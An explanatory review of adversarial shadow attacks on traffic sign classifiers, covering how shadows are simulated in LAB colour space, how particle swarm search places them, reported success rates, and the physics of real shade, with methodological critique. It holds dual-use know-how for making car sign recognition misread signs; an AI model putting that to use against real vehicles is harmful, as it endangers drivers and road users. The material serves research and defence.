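# Adversarial shadows on street signs: from the digital image to the real sign

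## Background: sign classifiers and the two places where a shadow can be added

An adversarial shadow is a dark patch on a traffic sign whose shape and position an algorithm has chosen so that an image classifier mislabels the sign. A person looking at the same sign sees an ordinary shadow and reads the sign correctly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. They made such shadows by darkening pixels in stored pictures of signs and by using a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a real one. The results can look alike in a photograph, but only the cast shadow is captured by a camera, and success with one method does not guarantee success with the other.

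Sign recognition is now common in ordinary cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of windscreen cameras for this purpose in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Some cars only show the driver a symbol on the dashboard, while others react to the sign.

### From the road to a label

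A roadside speed limit sign reflects some of the sunlight and skylight that falls on it towards an approaching car, where a camera lens focuses the light on a sensor. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues) describes one such camera. It adjusted its exposure automatically and took 25 frames a second, each 1360 by 1024 pixels. Its sensor recorded only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters called a Bayer pattern, and software later filled in the missing colours to produce a colour image.

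The sign fills very little of that image. According to Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset*, a motorway speed sign 90 cm wide covers about 50 pixels on a 1.3-megapixel dashboard camera 30 m away. It covers fewer pixels at greater distances, and motion blurs it as the car gets close.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of sign recognition into two tasks: detection, which finds the sign in the frame and puts a box around it, and classification, which names the sign. Between the two, software crops the image to the box and resizes the crop to the fixed dimensions the classifier accepts, often 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier then gives each of its classes a confidence score, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label.

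Some systems merge these steps, using detectors such as YOLO that locate and name objects in a single pass. Production cars may also remember the label after the sign is out of view. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed signs to four recent car models for one to three seconds and then hid the signs. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory a minute later and cleared it only when they passed the spot.

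In academic experiments, a person often locates the sign instead of a detector. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues cropped each image by hand in their main tests of stickers on stop signs. Zhong and colleagues drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame of their outdoor video. Locating the sign by hand helps the attack. When Eykholt and colleagues switched to partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, one sticker design that had produced the intended wrong label in every stationary photograph did so only 70% of the time on average.

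### Where each attack enters

A physical attack changes the scene, at the start of this chain. The attacker's change to the sign or the light on it must then survive the lens, the exposure setting, the colour processing, the crop and the resizing. A digital attack changes the image file or its pixel values after the camera has produced them and before the model receives them, so the alteration reaches the model exactly as computed. The difference between the two attacks' effects is called the digital-physical gap.

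Both kinds of attack aim to produce an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. Let f(x) be the label a classifier gives to an image x, and y the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered image x′ gets any wrong label, so that f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, chosen in advance, so that f(x′) = t. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines the two goals in the same way. The distinction matters on the road because misreading a stop sign as a 45 mph limit and misreading it as a yield sign differ greatly in severity. Zhong and colleagues could not choose the wrong label in advance, and they suggest this is because a shadow can change an image in too few ways.

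Many papers keep an alteration unnoticeable by limiting how much any pixel's value may change, for instance to no more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. Shadows far exceed such limits because they heavily darken a whole region. The argument that they will still go unnoticed is that people are used to seeing shadows.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it but can submit inputs and see outputs. Some black-box attacks use the model's confidence scores, and others use only its final label. The shadow attack of 2022 needs the scores but not the network's internals. Commercial sign recognition is closed to outsiders, and a car's display shows the driver only a sign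 or no sign, without the scores. An attacker would therefore have to design the shadow using another model and hope that it also fools the one in the car, which researchers call a transfer attack.

The two routes also require different things of an attacker. Casting a physical shadow requires a place to put an obstacle between the sign and a single strong light source, but no access to the car. To add a digital shadow, the attacker must be able to alter the image somewhere between the camera and the classifier, which in a moving car would mean first breaking into the vehicle's electronics. An attacker who had done that could replace the whole image and would have little reason to use a shadow.

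Digital shadows are therefore useful mainly for testing attacks before trying them with real shadows. A researcher can add them to thousands of pictures at little cost and without touching actual signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which studies a related attack, places simulated stickers on Street View pictures because, it explains, altering a real sign may be illegal or dangerous.

### The datasets and the two small networks

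Most of the test material comes from two collections of sign pictures. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* contains 7,855 annotated US signs in 47 classes, on 6,610 video frames. The frames came from several cameras, some are in greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. Some classes have very few examples, so researchers usually drop them. Zhong and colleagues kept the 16 most common classes and Eykholt and colleagues kept 17. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) also used 16, selected for picture quality, which left 3,509 images for training and 1,148 for validation. Results on LISA therefore normally cover about a third of its classes.

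GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is larger and more orderly. Stallkamp and colleagues drew 51,840 images in 43 classes from about ten hours of daytime driving. The images show more than 1,700 physical signs, each pictured 30 times as the car went past. Each image in the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* contains one sign with a border of about 10% around it, so no detector is needed to find the sign. All the pictures of a physical sign are in either the training set or the test set, so a network is tested only on signs that were not in its training data. At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only about 420 physical signs.

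The networks usually attacked are two convolutional neural networks that Eykholt and colleagues built on these datasets. Convolutional layers slide small filters over an image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. LISA-CNN has three such layers, followed by one fully connected layer that turns their output into class scores. GTSRB-CNN is a multi-scale design whose final classifier receives the output of the earlier layers as well as the last, so it uses both fine detail and overall shape. Eykholt and colleagues had no German stop signs for their outdoor tests, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB with American ones from LISA.

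LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are network designs, and each team trains its own version. LISA-CNN labelled 91% of unaltered test images correctly in the original paper, while Zhong and colleagues report 99.63% for their version. The figures for GTSRB-CNN are 95.7% and 99.00%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of images, since Zhong and colleagues removed those in which the sign was already dark or in shadow. Attack results from different papers therefore come from somewhat different networks and tests.

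Sign classifiers have been highly accurate on clean pictures since at least 2011, when convolutional networks in the GTSRB competition labelled the cropped images more accurately than the human test subjects did.

### How attacks moved from image files to signs

Until 2016, research on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed data straight into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested attacks without that access. They altered photographs of everyday objects, printed them on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran the new photographs through a standard image classifier.

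The attack's success on photographs depended heavily on how Kurakin and colleagues altered the images. With a crude one-step method, at the largest strength they printed, the classifier was right on 36.3% of the image files and 36.4% of the photographs, so printing did not weaken the attack. A finer, iterative method cut accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photographs. They called the share of successful alterations that a transformation undoes its "destruction rate", an early measure of the digital-physical gap. Their main result, that about two thirds of the images altered by the one-step method were still misclassified when photographed, somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because the classifier also got about a fifth of the unaltered photographs wrong.

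Digital methods did worse in a later version of the experiment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing erased alterations computed only on files. Alterations computed to account for printing and photography worked well on paper but poorly as files, so an attack can be more effective in either form.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts a 2017 dispute over whether such attacks threatened cars. One group argued that realistic changes of viewpoint would defeat the attacks. Others responded with attacks designed to survive those changes, including the stop-sign stickers. The first group then showed that the stickers did not fool detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied only classifiers, and pointed to follow-up work in which an improved version did fool a detector.

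Their black and white stickers resembled graffiti and were meant to make LISA-CNN classify a real stop sign as a 45 mph limit. It did so in all 15 photographs of the most successful design, taken at distances of 5 to 40 feet and at various angles, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone camera on a car moving at up to 20 mph.

Sticker attacks require someone to reach the sign, and printers cannot reproduce every colour that an algorithm specifies. By 2021 several groups had turned to light instead, aiming laser beams or projected patterns at objects. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, class these attacks as non-invasive because they don't modify the object, and add that ambient light easily disturbs them. Zhong and colleagues objected that a laser stripe or projected pattern looks artificial and draws attention.

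They proposed using a shadow instead, which can be cast without touching the sign or printing anything. A shadow also belongs to the normal appearance of a street, but this advantage is less certain because their experiments measured classifier errors and did not test whether drivers notice anything odd. Later work has sought a natural look by other means. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patches that resemble advertising logos or street art but that two commercial systems mistook for traffic signs.

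### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacked items that the model misclassifies. Studies differ in what they count as an item, a misclassification and a fair trial.

An attack can be counted as successful if the classifier outputs any wrong label (untargeted) or only if it outputs the label the attacker intended (targeted). *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduced the stop-sign stickers and scored the same photographs both ways. The attack succeeded in 95.56% of cases by the targeted count and 100% by the untargeted count.

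An attack's measured success rate depends on which images are counted. Eykholt and colleagues counted a photograph only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, which excludes errors that would have happened without the attack. Zhong and colleagues divided by all the images in the test set. Clean accuracy was above 99%, so this hardly changes their result, but it would considerably inflate the rate for a classifier that often fails on clean photographs.

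The choice of item makes the largest difference.

| Item counted | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edited test image | Zhong and colleagues, simulated shadows, LISA and GTSRB | 98.23% and 90.47% misread |
| Video frame | Zhong and colleagues, real shadow on one 25 mph sign, 220 frames | 100% misread, 95.91% as 35 mph |
| Drive past a sign | Wang, Xie and colleagues, stickers on signs, four car models | One verdict per pass: did the car display the sign when it should? |

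In the first row, the search fits a separate shadow to each image. In the second, one shadow has to work from every distance, which is harder, but the 220 frames come from a single approach to a single sign, so they are far from independent trials. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. Scattered errors would then cancel out, and a wrong label would win only if it persisted across frames. The 95.91% agreement figure in the table therefore deserves as much attention as the 100%.

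The kind of memory found in production cars makes the share of frames in which an attack works an unreliable measure of its success. Wang, Xie and colleagues give the example of an attack that works in half of the frames. It can fail completely at hiding a sign, because one stretch of correct readings is enough for the car to store the sign, but succeed completely at making a false sign appear, because one stretch of wrong readings is also enough. A shadow that turns a 25 into a 35 has to both hide the real limit and make a false one appear, so we can't tell from success in 50% of frames which limit the car will display.

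## Digital experiments: modelling a shadow and searching for its position

Zhong and colleagues achieved success rates of 98.23% and 90.47% on edited test images. They used a formula to darken part of each image roughly as a shadow would, and a search to choose which part to darken. They repeated the experiment at twelve levels of darkness.

### Darkening the pixels

Image files usually store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), a format that mixes brightness with colour. Zhong and colleagues convert the picture to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A, from green to red, and B, from blue to yellow). They then multiply L by a number k, the shadow coefficient, at every pixel inside the shadow, leave A and B unchanged, and convert the picture back to RGB. A smaller k gives a darker shadow.

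Two shapes determine which pixels are inside the shadow. The mask M is the set of pixels that belong to the sign, and P is a polygon, which in the main experiments is a triangle. Only their overlap, P ∩ M, gets darker, so a triangle that extends past the edge of the sign does not affect the background. For the pixel in row i and column j, the new values are:

L′(i, j) = k · L(i, j) if (i, j) is in P ∩ M, and L′(i, j) = L(i, j) otherwise

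A′(i, j) = A(i, j) and B′(i, j) = B(i, j) everywhere

A pixel from the white part of a speed limit sign might have red, green and blue values of 200 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its lightness is about 80.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and both colour channels are zero because the pixel is a neutral grey. With k = 0.43, the lightness becomes 0.43 × 80.6 ≈ 34.7, which converts back to a dark grey with all three RGB values at about 81. Because lightness is not proportional to light, that spot on a real sign would have to lose about 86% of its light to darken this much.

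The value 0.43 is the average ratio of L in the shade to L outside it, which Zhong and colleagues measured in 400 pictures from the SBU Shadow dataset, a public collection of photographs with their shadows marked. The ratios for A and B averaged 0.99 and 0.90, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, which they took as confirmation that a shadow mainly changes lightness. They also tried the colour spaces YUV and HSL, and found LAB the best choice. Because k varied widely between photographs, they tested values from 0.20 to 0.70.

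The ratio of 0.90 for B may mean a visible change of colour that the formula leaves out. Image software often stores A and B with 128 as the neutral value. If the ratios refer to that scale, a factor of 0.90 moves a neutral pixel about 13 steps towards blue.

The formula can also distort strongly coloured pixels. A stop-sign red with RGB values of 200, 40 and 50 has a lightness of about 44. Reducing L to 43% of that while keeping A and B fixed gives a colour that RGB cannot represent. The software cuts it back to the nearest allowed values, about 122, 0 and 0, which is a purer red than the original. Dimming the red, green and blue light by the same factor to reach the same lightness would give about 95, 13 and 18. A simulated shadow on a stop sign therefore changes the colour in a way that simple dimming does not, and a classifier may react to that change.

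Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*. They trained a neural network on pairs of lit and unlit pictures to simulate patches of added light, because they found that changing L alone could not reproduce the altered saturation of a sign's red area or the reflections from its black area.

### Searching for the position

With k fixed, the attacker has six numbers left to choose: the row and column of each corner of the triangle. Write V for the three corners, S(x, P, M, k) for the picture x after shading, and f_true for the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Zhong and colleagues look for the corners that

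minimise f_true(S(x, P, M, k)) over V, on condition that the top label is wrong.

This objective does not favour any particular wrong label or limit the size of the triangle. *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), shows the effect of leaving the size unlimited. In one example, a shadow optimised only to cause errors darkened nearly half of a 50 km/h sign, including the whole digit 5.

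An attacker with full access to a network can calculate the gradient, which shows how the confidence changes with a small change in each input number. A black-box attacker can only estimate it. The usual method, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), changes each number slightly, submits the result to the classifier and records the change in confidence. Zhong and colleagues tried this, but their estimates tended to either vanish or become enormous.

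They think this is probably because the corners have whole-number coordinates and each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it. Moving a corner slightly may therefore change no pixels, which makes the estimated gradient zero, while moving it a little further may darken a whole line of pixels at once and make the confidence jump.

Hsiao and colleagues later got ZOO to work on a similar problem, placing a circular patch of light on a sign. They restarted from a random point whenever the estimated gradient fell below a threshold, and repeated the process several times. Compared with particle swarm optimisation and a random-restart search, both adapted to the task, ZOO did slightly worse with few queries and better with more. A circle needs only a centre and a radius, so the search is easier than one over three corners. Still, the result suggests that estimated gradients might have worked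 for shadows with more effort.

Zhong and colleagues turned to particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate triangles, called particles, each with a position q (its six coordinates) and a velocity v. It also stores the best position p that each particle has reached so far and the best position g that any particle has reached. Here "best" means the lowest confidence in the true label. In its general form, one update is:

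v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − q) + c₂r₂(g − q)

q ← q + v

The first term carries over part of the old velocity, the second pulls the particle towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of these terms, and r₁ and r₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1.

*RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses PSO with typical constants to choose coloured shapes of reflected light. It sets w to 0.7298 and the other constants to 2.05, and adds a term of its own. In an example without that term, one corner of a triangle is at column 10 and moving at 2 columns per step. The particle's own best value for this coordinate is 14, and the swarm's best is 20. With random numbers of 0.3 and 0.2, the new velocity is 0.7298 × 2 + 2.05 × 0.3 × 4 + 2.05 × 0.2 × 10 ≈ 8.0, which moves the corner to about column 18. The other five coordinates change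 by the same rule. The algorithm then shades the picture with the new triangle, gets the classifier's scores and updates the stored best positions.

The search stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, or after a maximum number of iterations. If it fails, it can restart with a new random population. Zhong and colleagues allowed five runs in total.

The search stops at the first triangle that makes the classifier misread the sign, so the wrong label may score only slightly higher than the right one. A small change in the picture could then restore the correct reading. For their filmed trials, Zhong and colleagues used a more demanding objective, averaged over randomly altered copies of the picture.

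### Results on the two test sets

A query is one request for the classifier's scores on one shaded picture. The table gives six of the twelve values of k that Zhong and colleagues tested.

| k | Success, LISA-CNN | Success, GTSRB-CNN | Average queries, LISA-CNN | Average queries, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 97.37% | 26.6 | 98.3 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38.4 | 112.8 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91.2 | 126.8 |
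| 0.50 | 96.04% | 87.15% | 137.0 | 155.9 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% | 80.36% | 195.9 | 232.0 |
| 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293.4 | 343.4 |

Lighter shadows work less often and take longer to find. At k = 0.70, where the shaded area keeps 70% of its lightness, the search still finds a successful triangle for about seven pictures in ten. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) calculate that a shadow can lower a pixel's lightness, on a scale of 0 to 100, by at most 100(1 − k), which is 57 at k = 0.43 and 30 at k = 0.70. They extend this to a limit on the change in RGB by treating the conversion from LAB as multiplication by a matrix. The real conversion also involves cubing, so the RGB limit is less reliable than the one on lightness.

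The query averages leave out the pictures on which the search used up all its runs and failed, so they understate the total work, especially for light shadows. This omission may also explain why the LISA-CNN average falls from 306.7 at k = 0.65 to 293.4 at k = 0.70. As shadows get lighter, the hardest pictures become failures and are no longer counted in the average.

The success rates also exclude the signs that Zhong and colleagues removed as too dark, those with an average L below 120. This threshold implies that L runs from 0 to 255, as it does in many image programs, so 120 is a little under half of the maximum. They seem to have removed many signs. Their LISA success rates all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 733, which suggests that they attacked 733 pictures. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard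 Baselines*, report that the same version of LISA has 6,834 images, and they keep a fifth, about 1,367, for testing. If Zhong and colleagues divided the data in the same way, their attack covered only a little over half of the test pictures.

It is hard to tell how the dark pictures would have changed the result. Multiplying an already low L by 0.43 lowers it by less, so a shadow might do less harm. But Hsiao and colleagues excluded their darkest pictures because the classifier's confidence on them was so low that they were easy to attack. If Zhong and colleagues also removed dark signs from the training data, that could have made their networks more sensitive to shade.

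Shadows with more edges succeed more often. Zhong and colleagues compared polygons with three, five, seven and nine edges. On LISA-CNN the success rate rose only from 97.95% for triangles to 99.59% for nine-sided shapes, because triangles already succeeded almost every time. On GTSRB-CNN it rose from 90.80% to 97.59%, which reduced failures to about a quarter of the number with triangles. They kept the triangle because a many-sided shadow looks less natural, takes more computation and is harder to cast with a real object.

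Extra restarts helped less. Zhong and colleagues found that a single run of PSO succeeded on 95.91% of the LISA pictures and 87.76% of the GTSRB pictures. Five runs raised this to 98.36% and 90.74%, and a hundred runs to 99.18% and 93.22%. The five-run figures differ slightly from those in the main results and the polygon test, although the settings appear to be the same. The three LISA figures range from 97.95% to 98.36%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

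Other teams have reused these numbers more often than they have checked them. Wang, Mayor and colleagues used the same attack code and also excluded dark pictures when they tested a defence. The twelve values in their table for the undefended GTSRB-CNN match the 2022 results to the second decimal place. Because the attack uses a random search, they almost certainly copied these values instead of measuring them again.

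### Other networks and other disturbances

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN differ in design, training data and the number of signs they must tell apart, and any of these could explain the eight-point difference between their results at k = 0.43. Pavlitska and colleagues separated the effects of design and data by training both designs, a third sign classifier and five general-purpose networks on both datasets. They had full access to each network and attacked it with optimised patterns of pixel changes on a stop sign and a 30 speed limit sign.

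LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, and the general-purpose networks were usually much harder. On the LISA stop sign, the more visible version of the attack made LISA-CNN output the intended 45 mph label with 99% confidence. ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, gave the same wrong label with 89% confidence, while MobileNetv2, a small network designed for phones, resisted the attack. All three had correctly classified at least 99.7% of the clean LISA test images, so accuracy on clean images did not predict resistance to the attack.

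These attacks did not use shadows and covered very few signs, but they give a reason to expect lower success rates for shadows on other networks. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on a wider range of network designs. Which of the two standard networks is easier to fool can also change. When Wang, Yao and colleagues put digital coloured triangles on 200 pictures of stop signs, they fooled GTSRB-CNN every time but their version of LISA-CNN only 68.5% of the time. With shadows, LISA-CNN was the easier of the two to fool.

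Researchers have since applied simulated shadows to newer designs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the shadow attack as one of three tests of a training method. The tests cover two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They use both GTSRB and the usual 16 classes of LISA. MohajerAnsari and colleagues kept GTSRB-CNN but replaced PSO with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates. Their algorithm searches over the shadow's darkness as well as its shape. They also blurred the shadow's edges, which the 2022 formula leaves sharp.

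In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared digital shadows with two other natural-looking disturbances, patches of light and simulated obstructions. They tested specialised sign classifiers and general-purpose convolutional networks on GTSRB and on PTSD, a dataset of Iranian signs. All three types of attack had high success rates. The most resistant networks were those with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate or rescale the input before the rest of the network classifies it. Their advantage was greatest against shadows and light.

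Other experiments suggest that this protection is limited, though the spatial transformer may help with some changes of lighting. On LISA, Pavlitska and colleagues made a network with a spatial transformer classify a stop sign as a speed limit with over 99% confidence, although the altered sign looked very similar to the original. Hsiao and colleagues used patches of light to attack a network from the same public code. On daytime pictures from LISA, with 120 queries, their attack succeeded 73.0% of the time against this network and 82.2% against LISA-CNN. On night-time pictures, it succeeded more often against the network with the spatial transformer (98.8%) than against LISA-CNN (87.3%).

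### What the search contributes

A successful digital shadow proves that the classifier has a weakness, because it mislabels a sign that is still readable after a change to a region with a simple shape. The experiment can't show that light would ever produce those pixels. The formula gives the whole shadow a single value of k and a sharp edge, and the triangle may be somewhere no convenient object could cast it.

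The digital results also do not show how much of the attack's success is due to optimisation. Zhong and colleagues compared shadows of different darkness and shape, but did not report how often a randomly placed shadow fools the same networks. Without that comparison, the 98.23% success rate is hard to interpret. If random shadows often cause errors, the shadows of trees and poles will sometimes do so without an attacker, but if they almost never do, the danger comes from someone deliberately searching for the right position.

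The low number of queries does not show that PSO works better than random guessing. If 5% of random triangles fool the classifier on a picture, 91 random guesses, the average number of queries on LISA-CNN at k = 0.43, will include at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.95⁹¹, or about 99%. If only 1% of triangles work, the probability is still about 60%. At k = 0.20 the search succeeded on every LISA picture after an average of 27 queries, and random guessing would do as well if about one triangle in 27 worked. PSO also has to test its whole starting population before it can move any particle. With a swarm of 50, the size used in *RFLA*, many of those searches would have ended before the first update.

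Zhong and colleagues interpret the small benefit of extra restarts as a sign that PSO is effective, but the benefit would also be small if successful triangles were common.

Related experiments indicate that position and search matter, though they don't measure how much for shadows. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues moved a successful shape around an ordinary photograph while keeping everything else fixed. The positions that still fooled the network lay mostly around the main object. MohajerAnsari and colleagues gave their search a second goal, to disturb the regions a separate vision model focused on, and success over whole sequences of pictures rose by 11 to 18 percentage points. Hsiao and colleagues tested patches of light on daytime pictures. Going from 40 to 400 queries raised their success rate from 50.4% to 75.2% against GTSRB-CNN, but only from 76.0% to 86.5% against LISA-CNN, so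 most of the successful attacks on LISA-CNN needed little searching.

A direct test would be easy to run. To estimate the risk from accidental shadows, a researcher could draw random triangles on each picture, with the same k and about the same area as the optimised ones, and record how often a single triangle causes an error. To isolate the contribution of the search, the researcher could then give random guessing the same number of queries as PSO and compare the two success rates.

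The same check is possible on real signs. Zhong and colleagues cast a random shadow on a physical sign to measure k before designing the adversarial one. Running the classifier on a photograph of that random shadow would have given a first comparison with almost no extra work.

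## Theory: what sunlight and shade do to a sign

The digital rule for shadows multiplies lightness by the same number, k, everywhere and leaves colour unchanged, which is a rough approximation of real shade. Zhong and colleagues obtained k by casting a random shadow before each physical attack. On a real sign, k depends on how bright the sun is relative to the surroundings and on the angle of its light. It also differs between the white, red and black parts of the same sign.

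### The light left in a shadow

A sign in sunshine receives direct light from the sun and ambient light from everywhere else, including the sky, the road and nearby walls. A board held between the sun and the sign blocks the direct light. It also hides part of the sky, which removes some of the ambient light.

Le and Samaras (2020), in *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal*, express this in two equations. Let D be the direct light that reaches a point on the surface, E the ambient light, R the fraction the surface reflects, and a the fraction of the ambient light that still gets past the board. Then:

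light from a sunlit point = (D + E) · R

light from a shaded point = a · E · R

Dividing the second by the first cancels R and gives s, the share of its light that a point keeps in the shade:

s = a · E / (D + E)

All these quantities vary with wavelength, so s can differ between red, green and blue light. But at any one wavelength, the white, red and black parts of a matte sign all keep the same share of their sunlit brightness in shade.

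The direct light on a flat surface also depends on its angle to the sun. The light is strongest when the sun shines on the sign head-on, falls to half at 60 degrees from head-on, and is zero once the sun is behind the sign. Signs face oncoming traffic, so drivers heading south see signs that face north. In Europe or the United States, such a sign gets direct sun only early and late in the day in spring and summer. In autumn and winter it gets none, so nobody could cast a shadow on it by blocking the sun.

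Zhong and colleagues cite Le and Samaras for the assumption that shadows change only lightness, but Le and Samaras's model also allows a shadow to change a surface's colour. It fits a separate scale and constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, because the material and the sensor may respond differently in each. *Learning from Synthetic Shadows for Shadow Detection and Removal* (2021) uses one scale for all three channels but a separate constant for each, so its model also allows the colour to change.

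### What k means in terms of light

In the LAB formula, lightness follows the cube root of luminance, which is the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each colour. For all but the darkest surfaces, luminance is proportional to (L + 16)³. Multiplying L by k therefore leaves this share of the original luminance:

s = ((kL + 16) / (L + 16))³

For a white surface with L = 90, the share is (54.7 / 106)³, or about 14%, at k = 0.43 and (79 / 106)³, or about 41%, at k = 0.70. The table also shows how much stronger the direct light must be than the ambient light to produce each shadow, assuming the board blocks no ambient light.

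| k | Luminance kept by a white surface (L = 90) | Direct light needed, as a multiple of ambient light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 29 |
| 0.30 | 7% | 14 |
| 0.43 | 14% | 6.3 |
| 0.50 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 0.60 | 29% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 41% | 1.4 |

The darkest shadows in the digital tests are hard to produce outdoors. An upright sign usually receives light from a large part of the sky and a stretch of sunlit ground, so the direct sunlight on it is unlikely to be 29 times as strong as this other light unless the board casting the shadow also hides much of the sky. The 100% success rate on LISA at k = 0.20 is probably weak evidence of how the attack would perform on ordinary roads.

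The angle of the sun alone can change k. Suppose the sun delivers 6.3 times the ambient light when it shines on a white sign head-on, so that k is 0.43. At 60 degrees from head-on, it delivers about 3.1 times the ambient light. The shaded part of the sign then has 24% of the luminance of the sunlit part, and k rises to about 0.56. In the digital tests, raising k from 0.43 to 0.55 lowered the attack's success rate on GTSRB from 90.47% to 84.25%.

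Under a single shadow, k also varies across the sign. If shade leaves every part with 14% of its light, k is 0.43 for a white area with L = 90, about 0.34 for a red one with L = 44, and about 0.19 for a black one with L = 20. The digital rule uses 0.43 for all three, which makes the red and black areas too light.

This matters most for speed limit signs, where the classifier reads black digits on white. If the white area has an L value of 90 and the digits have one of 20, the white is about 26 times as bright as the digits. Real shade on a matte sign preserves that ratio, but the digital rule reduces it to about 11. The simulated shadow therefore lowers the contrast more than real shade would, which may make the digital attack more effective. The difference is smaller for glossy signs, because reflections of the sky brighten the black areas and so lower the contrast in real shade too.

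### Colour in the shade

The A and B channels are also calculated from cube roots, so uniform dimming shrinks them. If every wavelength falls to 14% of its original strength, A and B fall to about 52% of theirs, because the cube root of 0.14 is about 0.52. A stop-sign red with A = 61 and B = 35 would drop to about 32 and 17. The digital rule leaves them at 61 and 35, which explains why the red in a simulated shadow on a stop sign looks too pure.

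*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models understand the direction of shadows. It uses existing pairs of photographs that show a scene with and without an object to measure how much the object's shadow darkens each pixel. To recreate the shadow, it multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which prevents the excess saturation. Because the factor varies from pixel to pixel, the shadow keeps its soft edges. The method still leaves out any difference in colour between sunlight and shade.

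Zhong and colleagues measured average ratios of 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B in the SBU photographs. These values seem to contradict this arithmetic, because both ratios should be much lower if dimming roughly halves A and B.

The likely explanation is that image software such as the OpenCV library adds 128 to A and B in ordinary 8-bit images. A mild red with A = 10 is then stored as 138. Halving its true value to 5 lowers the stored value to 133, a ratio of 0.96. Even the strong red of a stop sign goes from 189 to 160, a ratio of 0.85, although its true A value has nearly halved.

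Zhong and colleagues do not state which scale they used, but their cut-off for dark signs fits only the 8-bit scale. The small spread of their A and B ratios also suggests this scale, because without the added 128, greyish areas would have A and B values close to zero, and the ratios between such values would vary widely. Since adding 128 pulls these ratios towards 1, ratios near 1 are weak evidence that a shadow leaves colour unchanged.

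On the 8-bit scale, a B ratio of 0.90 is a visible shift away from yellow and towards blue. Bluish light in the shade probably accounts for part of the shift. Dimming alone could produce all of it if the surfaces were yellow enough, since a true B that falls from 32 to 16 gives 144/160, or 0.90. But 32 is nearly as yellow as the stop-sign red and seems too high as an average for ordinary scenes full of concrete, asphalt and painted walls.

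Ibarra-Arenado, Tjahjadi and Pérez-Oria explain in *Shadow Detection in Still Road Images Using Chrominance Properties of Shadows* (2020) that a sunlit road receives both sunlight and skylight, while a shaded road receives only skylight. Air scatters short wavelengths most, so skylight is strongest in blue and direct sunlight is weakest in blue. Red and green differ much less between skylight and direct sunlight, which fits an A ratio close to 1.

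Even a modest difference in colour would be enough. Suppose a white sign in the shade keeps 12% of its red light, 14% of its green and 20% of its blue. Its true B value then falls from 0 to about −10, and the stored ratio is 0.92. The resulting RGB values are about 85, 92 and 109, a slate blue, whereas the digital rule gives a neutral grey of about 91 in all three channels.

Another weakness of the SBU comparison is that Zhong and colleagues compared shaded and unshaded areas within the same photograph, and these areas may contain different materials. Dark grass in the shade and a pale wall in the sun would give a low L ratio even if the shadow were faint. The average of 0.43 therefore reflects differences between objects as well as the loss of light. Photographs of one sign with and without a shadow, taken with the same camera settings, would separate the two effects.

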